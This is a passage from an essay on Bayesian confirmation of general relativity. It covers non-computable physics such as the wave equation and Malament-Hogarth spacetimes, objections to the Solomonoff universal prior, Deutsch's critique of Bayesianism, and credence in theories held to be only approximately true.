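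Some numbers can't be calculated to any desired accuracy by a program. Suppose we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let h be the sum of 3⁻ⁿ over every program n that eventually halts. If a program could calculate h to any accuracy, we could use it to determine which programs halt, but Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in general. We can run more programs for longer to get estimates that rise towards h, but we never know how close they are.

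In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that an ordinary physical equation can turn computable data into a non-computable result. Their example was the wave equation, which weak gravitational waves also obey. Suppose that a wave in three dimensions starts at rest, with a height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from a central point. If waves travel at speed 1, the height at the centre at time t is

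$$u(t) = f(t) + t\,f'(t)$$

The second term contains the slope of f because the wave focuses as it converges, so its initial slope affects the height at the centre. We can build f by adding ripples around r = 1, one for each program n that halts. If program n halts after s steps, its ripple has height zero and slope 3⁻ⁿ at r = 1, and is at most 3⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ˢ high anywhere. A computer can calculate f to within 2⁻ˢ by running programs for s steps, since those that halt later add less than that. But the slopes at r = 1 add up to h, so the height at the centre at time 1 is h, which no program can calculate.

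*On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) gives a version with a once-differentiable initial wave. According to *On Measurement and Computation* (2011), a 1997 result gives a solution that is non-computable around every point of a chosen region. *Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* explains that this is possible because linear operations of this kind preserve computability only if they are bounded, meaning small changes in the input make only small changes in the output. Solving the wave equation is not bounded because tiny ripples can have steep slopes.

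A machine that exploited this would be hard to build, because an error in the initial height of one part in a billion billion could still change the slope, and hence the result, by any amount. The example also requires arbitrarily fine ripples. If we know a limit on how sharply the initial wave bends, we can find its slope from two nearby heights. *Computing Solution Operators of Boundary-value Problems for Some Linear Hyperbolic Systems* (2013) proves that solutions are computable for a class of equations that includes the wave equation, given suitable boundary conditions and a fixed bound on the first and second derivatives of the initial data. In one dimension, waves do not focus, and the formula in *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) contains no slopes. The wave equation is therefore a reason to take care in specifying initial conditions, but only a weak reason to think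 that general relativity falls outside the computable hypotheses.

Black holes raise a harder problem. Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, argue that general relativity allows computations that no Turing machine can perform. In the standard solution for a rotating black hole, a computer can run forever outside while a traveller who falls in receives all its signals within a finite time on her own clock. If the computer is set to send a signal when a certain program halts, and she has received none by the end of that time, she knows the program never halts. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) discusses this as a challenge to the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine.

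In several physically relevant solutions of Einstein's equations, a traveller can reach a region that the initial conditions outside it do not determine (*A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture*, 2012). Strong cosmic censorship is the conjecture that, roughly, such regions do not arise from realistic initial conditions. If they do arise, the equations alone give no likelihood for readings made inside them. The same is true at a singularity, where the solution ends. A program for general relativity would have to stop at such a region or singularity, or add a rule that the theory doesn't supply. This matters little for predicting Mercury's orbit or the expansion of the universe, but it means that general relativity isn't a complete hypothesis about every possible reading.

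Geroch and Hartle think quantum gravity is a more serious candidate for a non-computable theory. One proposal is to sum over all possible four-dimensional shapes of the universe, counting each shape once, but no program can decide in general whether two descriptions are of the same shape. The sum might still be computable in another way. If it were not, they argue, the theory would still make definite predictions, but physicists would need new ideas to calculate each further decimal place.

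### If nature is not computable

A law whose predictions no program can calculate gets a universal prior of zero. Hutter thinks we can safely ignore the possibility that nature follows such a law, because finding a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, treats computability as a real assumption about nature that is hard to assess. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who saw no sign that nature is subject to "the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

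Hutter also claims that predictions would not be much worse. Consider a coin whose bias is a non-computable number. The uniform prior over biases also assigns this number probability zero, but it predicts the tosses well, and a short program can calculate its predictions. The universal prior includes that program. If the program is 100 bits long, the universal predictor's total expected loss exceeds the uniform prior's by at most about 100 × ln 2, or 69 nats, however many times the coin is tossed. The same reasoning applies to any computable method of prediction.

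This is a good reply for someone who only wants forecasts, although it guarantees little if no computable method predicts the data well. It also leaves the probability of the law itself at zero.

An observer could avoid assigning zero probability by using a different list of hypotheses. Pruss's prior covers every proposition that people can describe, and the height h of the wave can be described even though no program computes it. A list of computable hypotheses has the advantage that someone can, in principle, work out what each one predicts.

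### Which computer?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, just as the length of a formula depends on the alphabet. A general-purpose computer can simulate any other given a translation program, so changing computers changes K, the length of a theory's shortest program, by at most a constant, though that constant can be large. If the translation program for each direction takes 500 bits, one theory's K can rise by 500 bits while its rival's falls by 500, which changes the prior odds between them by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

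The choice of computer can give any theory a high prior. We could build a computer that runs Einstein's theory when it receives the single digit 1, and requires a 0 before any other program. General relativity would then have a prior of at least 1/2. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a lemma by Jan Leike and Hutter that leads to the same conclusion without a specially built computer. According to the lemma, mixing a universal prior with another prior that computers can approximate from below gives another universal prior. So someone who puts half her credence on general relativity, as Haldane did with his law, and spreads the rest by program length is still using a universal prior.

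*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies this to a string of ten 0s. In an ordinary programming language, "print 0 for ever" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then 1s for ever". In a language with suitably unusual instructions, the second program is shorter, so the prior makes a 1 more likely than a 0 as the next digit. The definition of the universal prior gives no reason to prefer the ordinary language.

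Hutter replies that translations between natural computers are short, and that nobody predicts from ten digits alone. If we supply the whole scientific record as background, the choice among reasonable computers matters much less. That is plausible, but it depends on a judgment about which computers are reasonable, and the universal prior was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary. In 2006, Markus Müller tried to define "reasonable" by giving less weight to computers that are hard for other computers to imitate, but he proved that no such weights exist for the set of all computers.

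Defenders also appeal to convergence. Each universal prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that two observers who start from such priors expect their predictions to merge as data accumulate. Sterkenburg adds that this result is weaker than it sounds, because predictions need not merge on every sequence, and for any given sequence we can choose two computers whose priors give it probabilities that differ by as large a factor as we like.

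*Realism about the external world* (2026) suggests relying only on results that hold for every universal computer. This is the most sensible policy. One such result is that every universal prior gives a positive weight to each computable version of general relativity. The figure of 10⁻³⁰¹ holds only for some computers, as does the claim that Newton's theory starts out more probable than Einstein's.

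Sterkenburg doubts that the method works because it favors simplicity. He points out that we can define exactly the same class of priors without basing probabilities on program length. The guarantee of good prediction comes from giving every computable hypothesis some weight, and it would still hold if the hypotheses were ranked differently. If so, the universal prior supports a positive credence in general relativity but does not independently prove that simple laws deserve more credence.

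### A prior that nobody can calculate

We can't calculate the prior even after we choose a computer. To show that a program is the shortest one that expresses the theory, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and for some of those we may never know whether they will eventually produce something. But any working program gives a lower bound on the prior. If someone wrote general relativity as a 20,000-byte program, its prior would be at least 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰. A shorter program would raise that bound, but there is no general method for finding how far it could rise.

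Predictions are even harder because the probability of the next digit is a ratio of two quantities that we can only approximate from below, so a better approximation can move the ratio in either direction. Defenders answer that the universal prior is an ideal that practical methods can approach, for example by spending a limited time searching for short programs.

An argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that any prediction method a computer can carry out gives probability zero to some computable sequence. We build the sequence one digit at a time, always choosing a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. For Laplace's rule of succession, we can start with 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we choose 1. Now the rule gives each digit a probability of 1/2, and we choose 0. Continuing in this way produces 010101…, one of the simplest patterns,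 but the rule never gives the correct digit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero.

Neth argues that two defenses of universal priors conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of computer is arbitrary by saying that all universal priors converge, and the objection that nobody can calculate a universal prior by saying that we can approximate one. But two computable approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they converge. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if two observers use such approximations, at least one must give positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement. We could require all approximations to give zero to the same sequences, but they would then all exclude some computable patterns from the start, and a universal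 prior was meant to exclude none.

A defender of the universal prior might say that her real credences follow it and that the approximations only help her report them. Neth doubts that a person or machine could have credences that no computation produces. Easwaran raised a similar doubt about infinitesimal credences, and it seems just as strong here.

The dilemma is a serious objection to the universal prior as a single standard for all reasoners, but a weaker objection to giving general relativity a positive prior. Putnam's argument shows that each computable prior fails to learn some computable sequence, but we can choose which hypotheses to give positive probability. Two physicists could each start from a computable list of theories that includes the same fully specified version of general relativity, with any positive weights they like. If that version were true, both physicists' predictions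 would converge to its predictions, even if their lists shared no other theory.

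## General relativity and quantum theory together: credence in theories believed to be inexact

Few physicists believe that any version of general relativity is exactly true. The field equations tie the curvature at each point to a definite amount of energy and momentum, but in quantum theory matter does not generally have a definite energy at each point. So the two theories can't both be exactly right as they stand. Gelman and Shalizi write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics are "universally agreed to be ultimately wrong", partly because they are incompatible.

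The belief that general relativity is inexact may not be universal among physicists. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports an open online poll of 1,675 people, mostly physicists, in which 17.7 per cent answered that gravity is not quantum. Some of that 17.7 per cent may expect Einstein's equations to hold without modification.

If an observer thinks that the two exact theories exclude each other, her credences in them can add up to at most 1. With a credence of 0.99 in quantum theory, she can give general relativity at most 0.01, and less if she expects something else to replace both. The same limit would apply if she were considering only three theories, so it doesn't depend on having infinitely many hypotheses. Further successes of general relativity would not raise her credence in it much, because they would equally support a successor that agrees with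 it to within the accuracy of every instrument.

### Deutsch's argument

The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, thinks such cases refute the Bayesian philosophy of science. By this he means the view that science aims to increase our credence in true theories, and that rational credences obey the probability axioms. His *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science* starts with the theory that nuclear fusion powers the Sun. Suppose the theory has an amount q of whatever science tries to maximise. If q were a probability, the theory's negation would have 1 − q. But "nuclear fusion does not power the Sun" explains nothing, so Deutsch thinks it has none of that quantity.

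Deutsch argues that the conjunction of quantum theory and general relativity has probability zero because the two theories contradict each other, yet it contains some understanding of the world and is "definitely better than nothing". He adds that if we expect a better theory to replace each of them, we believe their negations, even though our deepest knowledge of physics is in the false theories. He concludes that science seeks explanatory power.

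This is a good argument against measuring a theory's value by its probability. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" has probability 1 and explains nothing. But a Bayesian can measure belief by probability and value by something else, just as the chance of winning a lottery differs from the size of the prize. On that reading, 1 − q is only her credence that something other than fusion powers the Sun.

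Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, argues that Bayesians can adopt the whole Popperian method. Like Popperians, they reject a hypothesis when they observe something it gives probability zero, and they can accept Deutsch's views on explanation. When evidence is less decisive, they can also say how strongly it supports a theory, which Popperians can't.

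Jacobs (2025), in *Does Quantum Gravity Happen at the Planck Scale?*, points out that physicists already have a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics at low energies, and quotes a textbook according to which there is "nothing inconsistent" about the pair. That theory adds small quantum corrections to Einstein's. So the conjunction of quantum theory with the exact classical equations is still provably false and has probability zero, but quantum theory and a slightly corrected general relativity can be true together wherever the low-energy theory applies.

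### Does evidence support anything beyond itself?

In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker, Deutsch says that he accepts Bayes' theorem but objects to the idea that evidence supports the part of a theory that goes beyond the evidence. He relies on a result that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s.

Suppose that a hypothesis H entails the evidence E. Then H is equivalent to the conjunction of E and "H or not-E". Popper and Miller took the second of these to be the part that goes beyond the evidence. Learning E changes its probability by

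$$P(H \text{ or not-}E \mid E) - P(H \text{ or not-}E) = -\big(1-P(E)\big)\big(1-P(H\mid E)\big)$$

which is never positive. Take Haldane's prior for ravens, with half the credence on "all ravens are black" and half spread evenly. The first raven is black with probability 3/4, and seeing it raises the law from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability of "all ravens are black, or the first one isn't" falls from 3/4 to 2/3.

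The theorem is correct, but "H or not-E" is an odd choice for the part beyond the evidence. That statement would have been true if the first raven had been white, so seeing a black raven rules out one way it could be true. "The second raven is black" also goes beyond the evidence, and seeing the first black raven raises its probability from 3/4 to 8/9, so the observation can support a claim about unseen ravens.

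### Credence in an approximation

A Bayesian can also answer Deutsch by changing the proposition. She can consider whether general relativity's predictions are right to within a stated error in a stated domain, rather than whether the theory is true. If she has a credence of 0.99 in such a claim and 0.99 in a similar claim about quantum theory, her credence in both together must be at least 0.98, whereas the conjunction of the exact theories had probability zero.

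The domain here is the weak gravity of the solar system. Physicists usually measure the strength of gravity by GM/(rc²), where r is the distance from a mass M. This is about two millionths at the Sun's surface and 25 billionths at Mercury. General relativity predicts that Mercury's perihelion advances by an extra 42.98 arcseconds per century, and Berche and Medina's measurement is 42.6 with a standard deviation of 0.94.

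One observer spreads all her credence over possible advances, using the bell curve of width 50 that Jefferys and Berger gave to the adjustable Newtonian theory. The second gives half her credence to theories that agree with general relativity about Mercury to within one part in a billion, and spreads the other half over the same bell curve. Within the first half, she gives a hundredth to general relativity being exactly right. The table shows both observers' credences after the measurement.

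| General relativity's prediction for Mercury is right | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| to within 10 per cent | more than 0.999 | more than 0.999 |
| to within 1 per cent | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| to within 0.1 per cent | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| to within one part in a billion | 0.00000003 | 0.99 |
| because the theory is exactly true | 0 | 0.01 |

The first observer's credence shrinks with the tolerance, as it did for "almost all ravens are black". For the second observer, the measurement favours the narrow range over the bell curve by a factor of about 69, the same factor by which it favoured a point mass on general relativity earlier. The earlier result therefore holds for any range much narrower than the measurement error, and doesn't require anyone to believe the exact theory. The second observer's credence in the exact theory doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, but more measurements of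 this kind can't raise it above 0.01, because they don't change the exact theory's share of the narrow range's probability.

The second observer has a physical reason for her prior. According to *Perturbative dynamics of quantum general relativity*, a quantum theory of gravity exists at the scales where general relativity is "reliably thought to apply". In this theory, the leading quantum correction to the force between two masses is, as a fraction of the whole, of the order of

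$$\left(\frac{\ell_P}{r}\right)^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad \ell_P=\sqrt{\frac{\hbar G}{c^3}}\approx 1.6\times10^{-35}\ \text{metres}$$

Here ħ is the constant that sets the size of quantum effects, and ℓ_P is the Planck length. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the correction is about one part in 10⁹¹.

How far the domain extends is less certain. *Quantum gravity, effective fields and string theory* puts the upper limit of this approach at about 10¹⁹ GeV, far above any energy particle physicists now work with. Jacobs examines five arguments that current physics breaks down at the Planck length and finds that none succeeds. For example, if space has extra dimensions that are curled up but fairly large, the breakdown could come at much lower energies. *The effective field theory treatment of quantum gravity* (2012) suggests that there may also be trouble at extremely large distances. There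 is some dispute about gravity even at the scale of galaxies, where 11.5 per cent of Afshordi and colleagues' respondents preferred a modified law of gravity to dark matter to explain how galaxies rotate. It is safer to limit the domain to conditions that experimenters have tested than to extend it down to the Planck length.

Restating general relativity as an approximation removes its conflict with quantum theory, but the restated claim still covers measurements that nobody has made, so it needs a positive prior, just as the law about ravens did.

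### Prediction and explanation

A Popperian can object that this reply keeps the theory's predictions but abandons the theory itself. In *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, Deutsch (2016) defines a scientific explanation as a statement of what exists, how it behaves and how that accounts for what we observe. General relativity explains Mercury's orbit by the curvature of spacetime. The claim about errors of 1 per cent doesn't mention curvature, so Newton's law with a table of corrections for each planet could also satisfy it.

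Deutsch expects general relativity's predictions to hold in "any currently proposed experiment", although he presumes the theory is false. In his account, we expect a result if its absence would make the theory problematic, and only a good rival explanation can refute the theory. When neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, the good explanation turned out to be a badly attached optical cable rather than new laws of physics.

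The objection is right about the bare claim, since a table of corrections would not have led anyone to look for gravitational waves. But a Bayesian can also have a credence in a claim about what exists, not just about instrument readings, such as "at distances much larger than an atom, spacetime is curved, and matter curves it very nearly as Einstein's equations require". A deeper theory could explain why this claim is true. The claim is harder to state precisely than a tolerance in arcseconds, however, and if the deeper theory contained no spacetime at all, physicists might disagree about whether it had confirmed or refuted the claim.

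Deutsch's account lacks the probabilities that a Bayesian would use. An engineer planning a spacecraft's route needs to know how large an error to allow for and how likely a larger one is, and relying on the best explanation doesn't determine either. Bradley also finds Deutsch's definitions unhelpful, because they define "expected" in terms of "problematic" and "problematic" in terms of a failure to explain, without making clear when a theory fails to explain.

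The online essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (unrelated to Glymour's article of nearly the same name) proposes giving whole models degrees of truth instead of treating each theory as either true or false. General relativity can't be fully true, because it conflicts with quantum mechanics, but the essay argues that calling it false is absurd when it describes so much of the structure of the world. Under this proposal, general relativity would be truer than Newton's mechanics, and Newton's truer than Aristotle's.

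Degrees of truth fit how physicists talk, but according to the essay, nobody can yet define them. A commenter objects that if someone says a shop is 500 metres away, the error is a number of metres, not an amount of truth. A theory can be accurate in one respect and poor in another, and a single degree of truth would hide the difference. Specifying a tolerance and a domain makes the difference explicit, so this seems better where someone can supply them.

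### When every model on the list is false

Statisticians face the same problem, because they rarely believe that any of their models is exactly true. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but an observer considers only 0.5 and 0.8 and gives each a prior of 1/2. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the odds are about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 0.5, so she is almost certain that the coin is fair, even though it is biased.

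The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far each model is from the truth. If q(x) is the true probability of outcome x and p(x | θ) is the probability that model θ gives it, the divergence is

$$D(\theta)=\sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x\mid\theta)}$$

This is the expected loss per observation, in nats, from using the model instead of the true probabilities. It is 0.020 for the model with 0.5 and 0.105 for the one with 0.8. After n independent observations, the posterior is roughly proportional to

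$$P(\theta)\,e^{-nD(\theta)}$$

so the model with the smallest divergence ends up with nearly all the probability. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a version of this for infinite sets of models. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, use examples to show that such results need stronger assumptions than one might expect.

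A posterior close to 1 then means that a model is the closest on the list to the truth, and even that can fail when two models are equally close. Suppose that the coin is fair and the list contains only 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, heads and tails differ by 100 or more about 32 per cent of the time, and the odds then favour one model by more than 10¹⁷ to 1, although both are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect. As the tosses continue, the favoured model keeps changing indefinitely.

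This kind of closeness may also be wrong for the question being asked. The observer with three-humped errors wanted to know the centre, but the Cauchy curves closest to her data had the wrong one.

The posterior of 0.97 for general relativity against the adjustable Newtonian theory is likewise conditional on one of the two being true. Someone who believes neither is exactly true can still treat it as strong evidence about which better predicts the advance of Mercury's perihelion, but not as her credence in Einstein's equations.

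### Gelman and Shalizi's checks

Gelman and Shalizi conclude, more radically, that the posterior can't represent what most statisticians believe, because they don't believe their models and so their prior belief in the whole set of models is "not 1 but 0". Adding a catch-all hypothesis would not fix this with a small correction. They treat the prior as an assumption that stabilises estimates and that the data can test along with the rest of the model.

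They test a model by fitting it, simulating new data from it, and comparing the simulations with the real data. In a study of American voting, they began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that this model did not fit the data, so they let the effect vary by state and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

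Such a check doesn't require a rival theory. Mercury's extra advance alone is far enough from zero to reject Newton's theory combined with the assumption that there is no unseen matter. Gelman and Shalizi cite Newtonian physics around 1900 as a theory that clearly had serious problems before anyone had a replacement. Deutsch would call it problematic but not yet refuted.

The check finds faults that a comparison of posteriors would miss. The observer with the coin could have used such a check, since a fair coin gives at least 60 heads in 100 tosses less than 3 per cent of the time. But a check can't detect an error much smaller than the noise, so general relativity passes every test in the solar system whether or not it is exact. What we are entitled to believe about a theory that passes is a further question, and *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*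 (2019) reports that Gelman considers his own philosophy underdeveloped.

Gelman (2007) had already faced this question in an online discussion. He saw no use in assigning probabilities to three models he knew were false, and preferred to work with probabilities within a model. He then conceded that if he didn't accept the model, he couldn't fully accept those probabilities either. He thought he needed "some sort of robustness statement" about the model, but had no great answer for what it should be. For weak gravity, the claim with a stated tolerance and domain is such a statement, and an observer can have high credence in it.
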